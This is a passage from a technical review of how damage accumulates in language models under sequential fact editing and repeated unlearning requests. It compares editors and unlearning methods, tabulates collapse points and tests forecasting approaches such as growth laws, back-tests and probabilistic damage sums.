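*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* proposed a different damage variable in 2024. Any matrix can be written as a sum of separate channels. Each channel takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and sends it out along another direction. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest:

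$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

Ma and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far a key would have to move for the edited matrix to return the same value as before. The limit rises with the condition number, κ. If an edit changes the matrix by 0.1% and κ is 1,000, the limit is roughly the key's own length. This is a worst case, and most keys may move far less.

As Llama-2-7B was edited, the largest singular value kept rising while the smallest hardly changed, so the condition number added little information beyond the largest singular value. The table gives the largest singular value of the total change after CounterFact edits with three editors.

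| Editor | After 10 edits | After 50 edits | After 100 edits | After 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 14.1 | 75.5 | 127.9 | 191.0 |
| MEMIT | 7.5 | 15.6 | 23.4 | 935 |
| ROME | 7.3 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 57.6 |

Between 10 and 100 edits, MEMIT's figure grew almost exactly with the square root of the number of edits, as it would if the updates pointed in unrelated directions. Extending that trend to 200 edits gives 33, and even an exponential through the figures at 50 and 100 edits gives 52. The actual figure was 935, so extrapolating either curve would not have forecast it.

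The level of the largest singular value may be more informative than its trend. It reached about 15 after roughly 10 edits with MEND, 50 with MEMIT and 100 with ROME. In separate runs on ZsRE, general abilities deteriorated after 10 to 20 edits with MEND, between 50 and 100 with MEMIT, and after about 100 with ROME. A level of about 15 is therefore the closest thing in these studies to a critical value that several editors share. The match may be a coincidence, since there are only three editors, they change different layers, and the two sets of runs used different datasets. Recording the singular value and the test scores in the same run would be an easy way to check.

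Experiments with PRUNE also suggest that a few oversized channels cause most of the harm to general ability. PRUNE takes the singular values of the total change that exceed the largest one in the original matrix and shrinks them to just above that level. Ma and colleagues applied it only once in their main experiments. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2's scores on general tasks were close to zero without PRUNE and close to those of the unedited model with it. Editing performance was also very low without PRUNE and fairly stable with it. Cai and Cao found that after 1,000 MEMIT edits to Mistral-7B, edit success was 65% with PRUNE and 28% without it. But PRUNE did not delay the collapse points that Liu and colleagues recorded, so how much it helps seems to depend on the set-up.

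### Dominant directions and the question of warning

Zhang and colleagues argue that the damage comes from losing the original matrix's strongest channels. When they rebuilt Llama-3's feed-forward matrices from only the strongest channels, which made up 5% of the sum of the singular values, the model retained about 63% of its GLUE performance. They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100 and measured the strongest channels after each round.

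One measure compares the whole strong part of the edited matrix with the original, on a scale where 1 means they are identical apart from overall size. A second tracks how far individual input directions have turned. Edit success and GLUE scores fell rapidly after round 10, but the first measure dropped sharply only after about round 15.

Zhang and colleagues describe the two declines as closely matched, but the measure changed sharply about 500 edits after the model's behaviour did. A forecaster who relied on it would learn of the failure too late. The delay probably occurs because the similarity falls slowly at first. If editing adds a perpendicular part half as large as the original, the similarity is still 0.89, and it falls to 0.71 only when the added part is as large as the original.

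The individual directions turned gradually during the run, so tracking them may give earlier warning. In a longer AlphaEdit run, the best match between an edited direction and the original ones declined steadily to below 0.3 after 10,000 edits. To use this as an alarm, a forecaster would need to know how far the directions had turned just before behaviour changed and whether that amount was about the same for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but the published account includes neither.

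The weight norm is the other candidate. In all four editors that Liu and colleagues tested, the norm grew rapidly before the editing score collapsed, but they do not report how many edits separated the two. They also found that the model's hidden representations had shifted much further from their original state after 500 MEMIT edits than after 100. On Llama-3, MEMIT collapses somewhere between 100 and 500 edits, so this comparison cannot show whether the shift came before the collapse.

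None of these measures has been shown to warn of failure reliably, although the norm and the rotation of individual directions are worth testing. A useful alarm would have to go off well before failure in most runs and stay silent in runs where the model does not fail. It would also have to predict failure better than a count of edits, which requires no measurements of the model.

### How newer editors change the growth law

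AlphaEdit collects keys from ordinary text, finds the directions that those keys hardly use, and projects every update onto these safe directions, so that an ordinary key triggers almost none of the change. This doesn't by itself keep the weights small. If only a tenth of an edited key's squared length lies in the safe directions, the editor needs a weight change about 3.2 times as large as it would without the projection to write the same value. AlphaEdit also penalises large updates and changes to facts it has already written, which may be why its weight norm grew only twofold. The feedback between weights and values remains, and on Llama-3 the norm still grew rapidly before the collapse.

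Gupta and colleagues built the editor ENCORE to keep the new values and the updates small. They noticed that editors make new facts too probable. Llama-3 gives facts it could already recall an average probability of 0.49, but it gave edited facts 0.77 after MEMIT and 0.75 after AlphaEdit. ENCORE stops searching for a new value as soon as the new answer is the most probable one, and it adds a penalty for changing the matrix. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3, MEMIT's CounterFact score was 50.1, the level of a ruined model. Early stopping alone raised it to 57.2, the penalty alone to 71.9, and both together to 73.7.

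NAS breaks the feedback directly, because it rescales every new value to one length, τ, without changing its direction. The editor estimates τ before the run from 1,000 random facts, and it comes to about 5.3 for Llama-3 and 63 for GPT-J. In the growth law, s_new becomes zero and b_new becomes τ², which gives

$$x_n = r^n x_0 + \beta\,(1 - r^n), \qquad r = 1 - K s_{\text{old}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\tau^2 - b_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{old}}}$$

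In the measured range, r is between 0 and 1, so the squared norm settles towards β. If the matrix grows beyond this level, its old values are on average longer than τ, and the next edit tends to shrink it. This bound also depends on a fitted line, so it is only a prediction.

The table shows the collapse points that Liu and colleagues recorded for CounterFact edits made one at a time.

| Model | Editor | Collapse point without NAS | Collapse point with NAS |
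|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| Llama-3-8B | PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 |
| Llama-3-8B | RECT | 400 | About 1,400 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 4,000 | More than 20,877 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| GPT-J | PRUNE | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| GPT-J | RECT | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 17,000 | More than 20,877 |

Collapse came later with NAS in every case, which is good evidence that the feedback contributes to failure. The paper's headline figure, an average extension of more than four times, matches the Llama-3 results. On GPT-J the average is about 1.7 times, partly because the run ended before AlphaEdit with NAS had failed. The benefit does not come from weaker edits, since NAS slightly raised the score for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit on 1,000 single edits to fresh copies of Llama-3.

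NAS also helps editors that already limit the size of their updates. ENCORE collapsed in the long WikiBigEdit run when used alone, but finished with an average score of 63.50% when combined with NAS. This supports Liu and colleagues' argument that limiting each update does not remove the feedback.

MEMIT still collapsed with NAS, at 1,500 edits on Llama-3 and 3,200 on GPT-J, even though the norm no longer exploded. Some other kind of damage must have caused these collapses, most likely interference between edits. The exact size of the norm may also matter little once it is under control. When Liu and colleagues deliberately set τ too low or too high, between 4.64 and 5.95, the score after 4,000 edits stayed between 82.98 and 83.88, although τ² varied by 64%.

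REVIVE, a method from Zhang and colleagues, breaks each update into connections from the weight matrix's input directions to its output directions, then deletes every connection with a protected direction at either end. By default, it protects the directions with the largest singular values, which together make up 10% of the sum of all singular values. Because REVIVE filters finished updates, it can be added to very different editors. With MEND on GPT-J, it raised success on ZsRE after 1,000 sequential edits from 0% to 81.2%.

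REVIVE also slows the growth of the norm, although it sets no limit on the norm. In the GPT-J layer whose norm grew 199-fold under MEMIT, the norm with REVIVE rose from 105.5 to 153.6 in the first 2,000 edits and then only to 163.5 by 10,000. A straight line through the first two measurements predicts about 346 at 10,000 edits, which is far too pessimistic.

On Llama-3, raising the share of protected channels from 5% to 30% increased MEMIT's locality after 10,000 edits from 59.7% to 71.9%, but lowered its success on paraphrased questions from 86.0% to 67.6%. A maintainer can therefore choose how much collateral damage to accept by adjusting this share, but a life measured at one setting will not apply at another.

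These methods also make the forecaster's measurements less useful. With MEMIT and REVIVE, the strongest directions stayed perfectly aligned with the originals throughout the run because the filter blocks any change to them. Locality on Llama-3 still fell from 89.7% before editing to 62.2% after 10,000 edits and 56.9% after 20,000. With NAS, the norm likewise levels off while specificity keeps falling. A forecaster using either method has to find a damage variable that the method does not hold fixed, or extrapolate directly from the capability tests.

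## Forecasting the effects of repeated unlearning

A model edit is complete once the fact has its specified new value. Unlearning often has no such stopping point, because the developer wants the model to stop producing certain text but doesn't specify what it should produce instead. How much each unlearning request changes the weights depends on the loss function and on when training stops, and the same settings can do much more harm late in a series of requests than early in it.

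### How hard gradient ascent and NPO push

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to question x. Gradient ascent lowers this probability directly for the data to be forgotten. Negative preference optimization (NPO), introduced in 2024, does so with a push that weakens as the model forgets. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, write the two losses, each averaged over the forget data, as

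$$L_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi(y\mid x), \qquad L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_ref is the model before unlearning, β is a positive constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises both losses.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. The updates also push harder as the answer becomes less likely. The gradient on the model's raw score for a token with probability p is proportional to 1 − p, which rises from 0.05 when the token's probability is 95% to 0.99 when it has fallen to 1%.

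The NPO loss can't fall below zero. If r is the ratio of the current probability to the reference probability, its push is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0. Suppose that each full-strength step lowers the log-probability of an answer by 1, and that β is 0.1. Gradient ascent lowers it by 100 after 100 steps and by 1,000 after 1,000 steps, while NPO lowers it by about 29 and 53. NPO slows the slide a great deal but doesn't stop it.

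Over a series of requests, the damping also depends on which model is the reference. If the maintainer resets the reference to the current model before each request, w starts at 1 every time. If the original model stays the reference, w starts below 1 for data that earlier requests have already made less probable, so the updates on that data are weaker.

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the difference in lower bounds for a simpler case, logistic regression. Under certain conditions on the data, the gradient ascent loss falls by at least a fixed amount at every step, forever. An alternative that does converge is the task vector method, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on the data to be forgotten, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original. Developers who use gradient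 ascent or NPO often add a retain term, which trains the model on data it should keep or penalises changes to its answers on that data.

### Whether losses from separate requests add up

The closest published test of additivity for unlearning comes from Wuerkaixi and colleagues. They used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors that researchers first teach to a model and then remove. In one run, the model unlearned five groups of four authors in sequence, using NPO with a retain term. In the comparison, it unlearned each group separately, starting from the original weights each time. The researchers tuned the learning rates so that forgetting was about equal in both, as measured by how much the model's answers still overlapped with the true ones.

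Of the two sets of losses, the sequential ones were larger, and the gap widened with each request, so the requests did not all reduce utility by the same amount. In separate results for Phi-1.5, a small open model, utility (a combined score on retained authors, real authors and general knowledge) started at 0.5237 and fell by 0.041, 0.035, 0.066, 0.073 and 0.125 over five successive requests. The last request reduced utility by about three times as much as the first, even though the usual procedure for these baselines halved the learning rate after every request.

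This rules out adding up losses of utility, but it doesn't refute the linear damage rule, which can be exact even when the decline steepens. To test the rule, a laboratory would first need to know how many requests of each kind the model can take before it fails. Wuerkaixi and colleagues provide some of this data. When they used NPO with a retain term, the utility of Llama-2-7B fell to zero on the third or fourth request to forget BBC news articles, and by the end of three requests to forget Harry Potter books. But these counts are too coarse for a damage sum, and the researchers did not use them to predict when a mixed series would fail.

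Their explanation of the growing losses on TOFU is a bigger problem for the rule. They distinguish two effects. "Accumulative decline" is the total harm from individual requests. "Cascading degradation" arises because unlearning one request can make the model partly forget the next request's data. If the maintainer then trains on that half-forgotten data as much as usual, the model unlearns it too deeply and loses more of its other abilities. In the TOFU run, the model's probability for the answers in each new group had dropped substantially before that group was unlearned.

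A proposition about logistic models makes the idea precise. Take two forget sets whose examples match in pairs, with the same labels and similar inputs, and run gradient ascent for T steps on each. Let Δθ_seq be the weight change during the second request when it follows the first, and Δθ_alone the change when it starts from the original weights. Then

$$\|\Delta\theta_{\text{seq}}\|_{X^{\top}X} > \|\Delta\theta_{\text{alone}}\|_{X^{\top}X} + TC\sqrt{n}$$

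where n is the number of examples, C is a positive constant that depends on the data, and the subscript means that the change is measured by how far it shifts the model's scores on the second set. The reason lies in the factor 1 − p. If the model starts out 95% sure of an answer, the first step pushes with a strength of 0.05. If an earlier request has already reduced that to 60%, the strength is 0.40, eight times as much, and the extra movement accumulates over the T steps.

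The proposition measures change only on the data being forgotten, not the effect on utility. It also assumes the same number of steps in both cases, whereas the TOFU experiment matched the amount of forgetting. Matching should have removed most of the over-unlearning that the proposition describes, yet the sequential losses were still larger. Either the overlap score did not capture some of the extra depth of unlearning, or the model had become more fragile in general. If the model had become more fragile, cascading degradation would explain only part of the loss.

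A run that alternated between BBC news articles and Harry Potter books suggests that similarity between requests matters. When a Harry Potter request followed a news request, all the methods lost only a little utility, less than when it followed another Harry Potter request. The baselines then lost a lot when the requests returned to news. This looks like damage that makes a model vulnerable to related requests in particular, which a single damage variable could not represent. But the third request in a series often does more harm anyway, so separating the two explanations would require a run with an unrelated third request.

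A maintainer who can wait might avoid much of the problem by saving up unlearning requests and processing them together. When Wuerkaixi and colleagues unlearned all the groups so far in one joint run, with the amount of forgetting matched, utility declined only mildly as the number of groups grew. Saving up requests seems to help for the same practical reason as it does with MEMIT edits, although privacy law may not allow long delays.

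The paper's own method, ALKN, builds on task vectors and trains less intensively on data that the model has partly forgotten. It also steers each request towards different weights. On Phi-1.5, utility after the five requests was 0.513, 0.485, 0.463, 0.458 and 0.453. The second request reduced utility the most, and the losses shrank after that. The final figure is 87% of the original, which is good but below the paper's general claim that the method keeps over 95%.

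### Forecasting from the first request

Suppose each unlearning request removes 3% of a model's remaining utility. After 20 requests the model has 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of its original utility, and after the 23rd it has less than half. If losses compounded this steadily, a maintainer could measure the loss from the first request and calculate the rest.

Repeated unlearning can go badly wrong, as it did in a series of four requests on MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) applied SimNPO, a version of NPO without a reference model, to Llama-2-7B, both alone and with an added term that pushes the model's internal representations of the forget data away from those of the data it should keep. The table gives the scores on questions about retained articles.

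| Method | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| SimNPO with the added term at 0.3 strength | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 |
| SimNPO with the added term at full strength | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |

After two requests, the 0.3-strength variant scored slightly higher than plain SimNPO. If its score had kept falling by the same proportion with each request, it would have been 0.364 after the third and 0.320 after the fourth, but it collapsed to 0.103 and 0.061. The same calculation for plain SimNPO misses the third score by 0.07 but gives 0.297 for the fourth, which is almost exactly right. A forecaster who had only the first two scores for each method would have had no reason to trust one forecast more than the other.

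Results after the first request are also a poor guide to choosing settings. At that point, the variant that later collapsed looked better than the full-strength one, which lost only 3% between the first request and the last. Tang and Khanna conclude that repeated requests need the full strength. That may be right, but each row appears to be one run, and the intermediate strength did worse than both none and full, an odd ordering that more runs might change.

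The amount of forgetting also differed across the four requests. Under plain SimNPO, the forget score, which is 1 when the model has forgotten as much as one retrained without the data, rose from 0.556 after the first request to 1.000 after the fourth. At full strength, it fell from 0.839 to 0.604, so some of the stability at full strength may come from forgetting less. A forecaster should record how much the model forgot after each request along with how much performance it lost.

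Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, give utility after each of five TOFU requests for several methods, which allows a broader check. Their own addition, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), works on each layer's weight matrix. After a request, it records the main directions of the layer's inputs on the forgotten data as the columns of a matrix V. It then replaces every later gradient G by

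$$\tilde G = G\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

so that later updates have no effect on inputs along those directions. AlphaEdit uses a similar projection to protect ordinary knowledge, whereas COP protects earlier deletions, so that later training neither restores the forgotten data nor pushes it down further.

The forecast in the next table assumes that every request causes the same relative loss of utility as the first. All figures are shares of the original model's utility. IDK is a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know".

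| Source | Model | Method | After request 1 | Forecast for request 5 | Observed after request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues | Phi-1.5 | NPO with retain term | 92% | 66% | 35% |
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues | Phi-1.5 | ALKN | 98% | 90% | 87% |
| Belieni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Gradient ascent | 87% | 51% | 27% |
| Belieni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | NPO | 97% | 88% | 83% |
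| Belieni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | SimNPO | 90% | 58% | 77% |
| Belieni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | IDK | 94% | 73% | 6% |
| Belieni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | ALKN | 89% | 56% | 1% |
| Belieni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | NPO | 99% | 93% | 68% |
| Belieni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Gradient ascent with COP | 88% | 52% | 77% |
| Belieni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | IDK with COP | 83% | 40% | 78% |
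| Belieni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | NPO with COP | 92% | 66% | 86% |

The forecast comes close in only two cases, ALKN on Phi-1.5 and NPO on the 1B model, where utility fell by an average of about 3% and 4% per request. For most of the other methods without COP, forecasts based on the first request are much too optimistic. The worst case is IDK, which did less harm at first than gradient ascent or SimNPO but left the model with only 41% of its utility after the second request and 7% after the third. With COP, the forecasts are too pessimistic because the first request does most of the damage.

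The table also contains very different results for ALKN, which kept 87% of utility in its developers' tests and 1% in those of Belieni and colleagues. The models and request sizes differ, and Belieni and colleagues say they tuned every method for the best trade-off. As with AlphaEdit on Qwen, the safest assumption is that a measured life applies only to the implementation and set-up tested. COP has so far been run only once per setting, on models of up to 3 billion parameters, so its results may be equally hard to transfer.

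A low utility score may also be temporary. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, the 3B model's utility under plain gradient ascent fell from 0.482 after the third request to 0.004 after the fourth, then rose to 0.366 after the fifth. Utility is the harmonic mean of four measures, so a drop in just one of them might explain the low score. If one measure fell to 0.001 while the others stayed at 0.6, the mean would be 0.004. A forecaster would need to see the four measures separately to know whether the model had failed.

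COP has one limit that a maintainer can calculate in advance. In these experiments, each request could reserve up to 256 directions per layer. Most layers in the 1B model have 2,048 input directions, so eight requests that used their full allowance would leave no directions to update in those layers. Unlearning would then stop working there, even if the model otherwise worked well. Reserving fewer directions per request delays this but protects earlier deletions less.

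### Hundreds of small requests

Five requests are too few to show the shape of a long decline. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer series, in which each request removed one item from a set of 600 invented personal records, copyrighted texts and harmful statements. Removing a single item from Llama-3-8B by gradient ascent made little difference, but in a series of 100 requests, accuracy on both forgotten and retained items fell rapidly within the first 25.

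Their main experiments continued to 300 unlearning requests on five models. They measured retained knowledge by comparing the unlearned model with a reference copy that had never learned the forgotten items. A score of 1 means the two do equally well on the retained items, and the score falls to 0 if the unlearned model can no longer answer them. The reference model's MMLU and GSM8K scores are in brackets.

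| Model | Method | 60 requests | 120 requests | 180 requests | 300 requests | MMLU at 300 | GSM8K at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 (66.0) | 0.0 (58.8) |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 58.4 (66.0) | 50.8 (58.8) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | NPO | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 23.1 (67.0) | 0.0 (76.4) |
| Yi-6B | NPO | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 24.4 (64.0) | 0.0 (38.4) |
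| Qwen3-14B | Gradient ascent | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 45.3 (80.0) | 0.0 (84.8) |
| Qwen3-14B | Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 68.1 (80.0) | 0.0 (84.8) |
| Qwen3-14B | NPO | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 72.1 (80.0) | 57.9 (84.8) |
| Qwen3-14B | FIT | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 79.2 (80.0) | 74.3 (84.8) |

NPO lasted longer than gradient ascent on both models where the table allows a comparison, as its weakening push would suggest. No single growth law fits all the declines, even on one dataset. On Qwen3-14B, compounding the loss from the first 60 requests predicts a score of 0.31 for gradient ascent after 180 requests, but the true score was 0. For NPO, it predicts 0.24 after 300 requests, but the true score was 0.40. On Yi-6B, the final prediction of 0.09 is close to the true score, but the decline was slower than predicted at 120 requests and faster at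 180.

These requests are also much smaller than the ones in TOFU. A fall to 0.75 over 60 requests is a loss of about 0.5% per request, so the number of requests a model can take before failing is meaningful only if we also know how much data each request contains.

The choice of test matters as much for unlearning as for editing. After NPO, the two Llama-3 models had nearly identical scores on retained items, 0.09 and 0.07, but one still did well on MMLU while the other scored at about chance. With the KL penalty, which discourages changes to answers on retained data, Qwen3-14B scored 68.1 on MMLU but solved no GSM8K problems.

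Xu and colleagues designed FIT around three suspected causes of collapse. FIT skips passages that closely repeat earlier requests, because repeatedly suppressing the same common words can drive their probability to zero in every context. It updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most to the request. It also picks a gentler or harsher unlearning method based on the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, which is available before training starts.

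That last feature made the biggest difference. Without it, the score on Llama-3-8B was 0.82 after 60 requests, then fell to 0.49 and 0.10 at the next two checkpoints. Gradient length might therefore be a usable measure of load for unlearning requests, much as update size is for edits. The obvious next experiment would be to sort requests by gradient length and measure how many from each group the model can take before it fails.

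### The model's earlier training

The effects of unlearning depend on a model's earlier training, according to Yu and colleagues. They fine-tuned five open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets: instructions, TOFU facts, maths, and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied only the position of the refusals in the sequence, then made every model unlearn the refusals with identical settings.

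The results depended heavily on the order. Under gradient ascent, the change in GSM8K accuracy varied by 24 percentage points between the four orders on Llama-2-13B and by 28 on Qwen2.5-14B. Forgetting varied too. On Llama-3.1-8B, the log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the refusals came first in training and by 2.9 when they came last. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect and report one exception among 15 combinations of model and method. Their table seems to contain two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models, but the pattern is still strong.

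Recently learned data may need more training to remove, so each request to remove it would strain the model more. A forecaster who uses recently learned facts to measure how many requests a model survives could get the wrong answer for facts from pretraining.

Yu and colleagues also prove, for linear regression with more parameters than data, that gradient ascent magnifies differences in history. If Δθ₀ is the difference between the weights of two models trained on the same data in opposite orders, then after t steps of size η on k forgotten examples with inputs X, it is

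$$\Delta\theta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\right)^{t}\Delta\theta_0$$

Every step multiplies the part of the difference between two models that affects the forgotten examples by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.05, it grows about 130-fold in 100 steps. The proof doesn't cover language models, but in the experiments some models with nearly identical predictions diverged within a few updates. Two models with the same test scores can therefore fail after different numbers of further edits, and a damage variable based on scores alone wouldn't reflect that difference.

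These findings concern the order of training before unlearning, and only for methods that use just the data to be forgotten. Adding a retain term might reduce the dependence on history. Earlier unlearning requests also train the model, so their order may matter too, but checking this would require the same sort of sequence test as for edits.

### Training every request from the same starting point

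One way to remove the effect of order is to stop building each request on the last. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, do this for models that handle images as well as text. For every request, they train a separate adapter, a small set of weight changes, starting from the same base model W₀. After s requests, the deployed weights are

$$W_s = W_0 + \alpha\,\text{Merge}(\Delta W_1,\dots,\Delta W_s)$$

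where α sets the overall strength. If merging just meant adding, the order obviously couldn't matter. Their procedure, MCU, is more elaborate. It keeps the strongest directions of each adapter, scales down unusually large rows, and adjusts the directions so that different requests cancel each other less. But it treats all the adapters alike, so the same set of requests should produce the same model in any order, apart from rounding errors.

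Unlearning requests can still affect each other when their order is removed. When Wang and colleagues left one request's adapter out of the merge, the model still partly forgot that request's data, because the other adapters overlapped with it. In a sequential run, it would be hard to tell whether overlap or a model that had grown fragile caused this forgetting. Here fragility can't be the cause, since every adapter comes from an undamaged model.

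Damage still accumulates with MCU, but slowly. On Qwen2-VL-7B, its accuracy on image questions about retained data was 91.6% after 10 requests, 85.4% after 50 and 75.6% after 100, compared with 88% to 89% for the original model. Accuracy with a sequential method that combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing retained answers fell from 79.3% after 10 requests to 13.8% after 50, and there was no valid result at 100. MCU did less well on text questions, where retained accuracy had already dropped from 94.6% to 80.3% after 10 requests.

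Merging is useful to a forecaster mainly because repeating it takes little compute. A laboratory with 100 stored adapters could merge and test many random sets of 10, 20 or 50, then measure how damage changes with the number of adapters and how much it varies between sets of the same size. It could also withdraw one request without disturbing the others. But the maintainer has to keep the base model, which still contains everything people have asked to have erased.

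## Testing a forecast and deciding when to stop editing

Damage sums, growth laws and measures of distortion can give very different forecasts for the same model. Before relying on one, a maintainer can back-test it, which means fitting it to the early part of a finished run and checking how well it predicts the rest. For model edits, the steps are:

1. Make at least five copies of the model and edit each with a different set of facts until it fails. The facts should resemble the corrections that the maintainer expects to make.
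2. Fit each rival model to the early checkpoints of these pilot runs.
3. Predict the later checkpoints and the collapse point, and choose the model that does best.
4. Repeat the predictions on new streams of edits, using facts that appear in none of the pilot runs, and score only these.

A sensible score is the ratio of the predicted number of edits before failure to the actual number. Optimistic errors need a separate count because they lead people to use a model that has already failed. If checkpoints show only that the model failed between two edit counts, any prediction in that range counts as correct. The simplest baseline is the median number of edits before failure in the pilot runs, which requires no measurements of the model being forecast. A growth law is worth fitting only if it predicts better than this baseline.

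### A back-test on published figures

Zhang and colleagues recorded the weight norm of one GPT-J layer every 2,000 edits under MEMIT, which gives enough data for a small back-test. The forecasts below are new calculations from their measurements. Each curve is a least-squares fit to the norms at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 edits, except the exponential, which is fitted to their logarithms.

| Forecast | Norm at 8,000 edits | Norm at 10,000 edits | Average error |
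|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 16,506 | 20,217 | 11% |
| Exponential | 19,946 | 30,430 | 45% |
| No growth after 6,000 edits | 13,012 | 13,012 | 22% |
| Recorded value | 13,872 | 20,947 | |

The straight line forecasts best overall, although assuming no growth gives a better forecast for 8,000 edits. Including the unedited model's norm of 105.5 in the fits changes the line's forecasts only slightly but raises the exponential's forecast for 10,000 edits to about 522,000.

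This result isn't a good reason to use straight-line forecasts for a model in service. GPT-J had probably collapsed by the first of these checkpoints, so the test covers a period when a forecast is no longer useful. The test also uses a single run, which leaves step 4 undone.

A second test uses data from Ren and colleagues, who measured the edit success of Llama-3.1-8B after 1, 10, 20, 50, 200, 500 and 1,000 edits. With MEMIT, edit success fell gradually from 0.79 to 0.71 over the first 500 edits. A straight line and an exponential fitted to those six scores both predict 0.66 at 1,000 edits, but the recorded score had collapsed to 0. The straight line does not fall below half the starting score until about 3,800 edits. For AlphaEdit, the same two types of fit predict 0.78 at 1,000 edits, and the recorded score was 0.74.

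The same procedure misses by 0.04 with one editor and by 0.66 with the other, and the first 500 edits don't show which will happen. Edit success is a poor measure of general capability, but capability scores can also stay flat before a collapse. Extrapolating a healthy model's scores assumes that it will stay healthy, so forecasting a collapse requires data from pilot runs that continued until the model failed.

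### When each edit adds a random amount of damage

Even a correct model of damage can't predict exactly when a language model will fail if the future edits are unknown. Accumulated-shock models describe this uncertainty. In these models, each edit adds a random amount of damage, and the language model fails when the total reaches a threshold L.

Suppose that the damage per edit has mean m and standard deviation s, and that the edits are independent. After n edits, the total damage has mean nm and standard deviation s√n. The mean reaches the threshold after L/m edits, and at that point the total is uncertain by s√(L/m). Since each edit adds m on average, dividing by m converts this uncertainty into a number of edits:

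$$\text{life} \approx \frac{L}{m}, \qquad \text{spread} \approx \frac{s\sqrt{L}}{m^{1.5}}$$

With L = 1, m = 0.001 and s = 0.003, the model fails after about 1,000 edits, give or take 95. The spread is small even though the standard deviation of the damage per edit is three times the mean, because edits that do more damage than average and edits that do less largely cancel out over a long run.

Uncertainty about the threshold doesn't cancel out. If L is uncertain by 30%, the life is uncertain by about 300 edits, and the combined spread is 315 edits. Knowing the damage from every future edit in advance would reduce that only to 300. If both uncertainties are treated as normally distributed, a maintainer who accepts a 1% chance of failure can make about 800 edits when the threshold is known exactly, but only about 290 when it is uncertain by 30%. Measuring the threshold on more pilot runs is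 therefore a better use of effort than predicting the difficulty of individual edits.

The mean damage, m, is also uncertain. An estimate from 100 pilot edits has a standard error of 0.0003, which is 30% of m. Using about 1,000 pilot edits reduces the standard error to 10% of m.

Independence is the weakest assumption. Corrections tend to arrive in groups, and facts about similar subjects can interfere with one another. If edits came in groups of 25 and every edit in a group did the same damage, the spread would be five times as large, or about 470 edits. The formula also fails if edits do more damage as the model deteriorates, although it may still work on a rescaled damage variable.

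### A probability in place of a date

The linear damage rule also has a probabilistic form. *Probabilistic formulation of Miner's rule and application to structural fatigue* derives it from three assumptions:

- All randomness comes from the initial state of the part, such as hidden flaws in the metal.
- The damage from a load cycle depends only on the part's current state and the severity of the cycle.
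- Lives under different loads have the same distribution apart from a scale factor, so if lives under heavy loads vary by 20%, lives under light loads do too.

Under these assumptions, an engineer who adds up fractions of the median lives gets the median life under a mixture of loads. Adding up fractions of the lives that 95% of samples survive gives the life that 95% survive under the mixture. If lives follow a Weibull distribution, a common choice for fatigue, and D is the damage sum calculated from median lives, then

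$$P(\text{survive}) = 0.5^{\,D^{c}}$$

where c is larger when lives vary less. The table gives the chance of survival for three values of c, which correspond to standard deviations of about 52%, 28% and 12% of the average life.

| Damage sum | c = 2 | c = 4 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.99 | Almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

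A damage-sum limit of 0.7 is therefore fairly safe if lives vary by 12%, but if they vary by 52%, more than a quarter of models would fail before reaching it.

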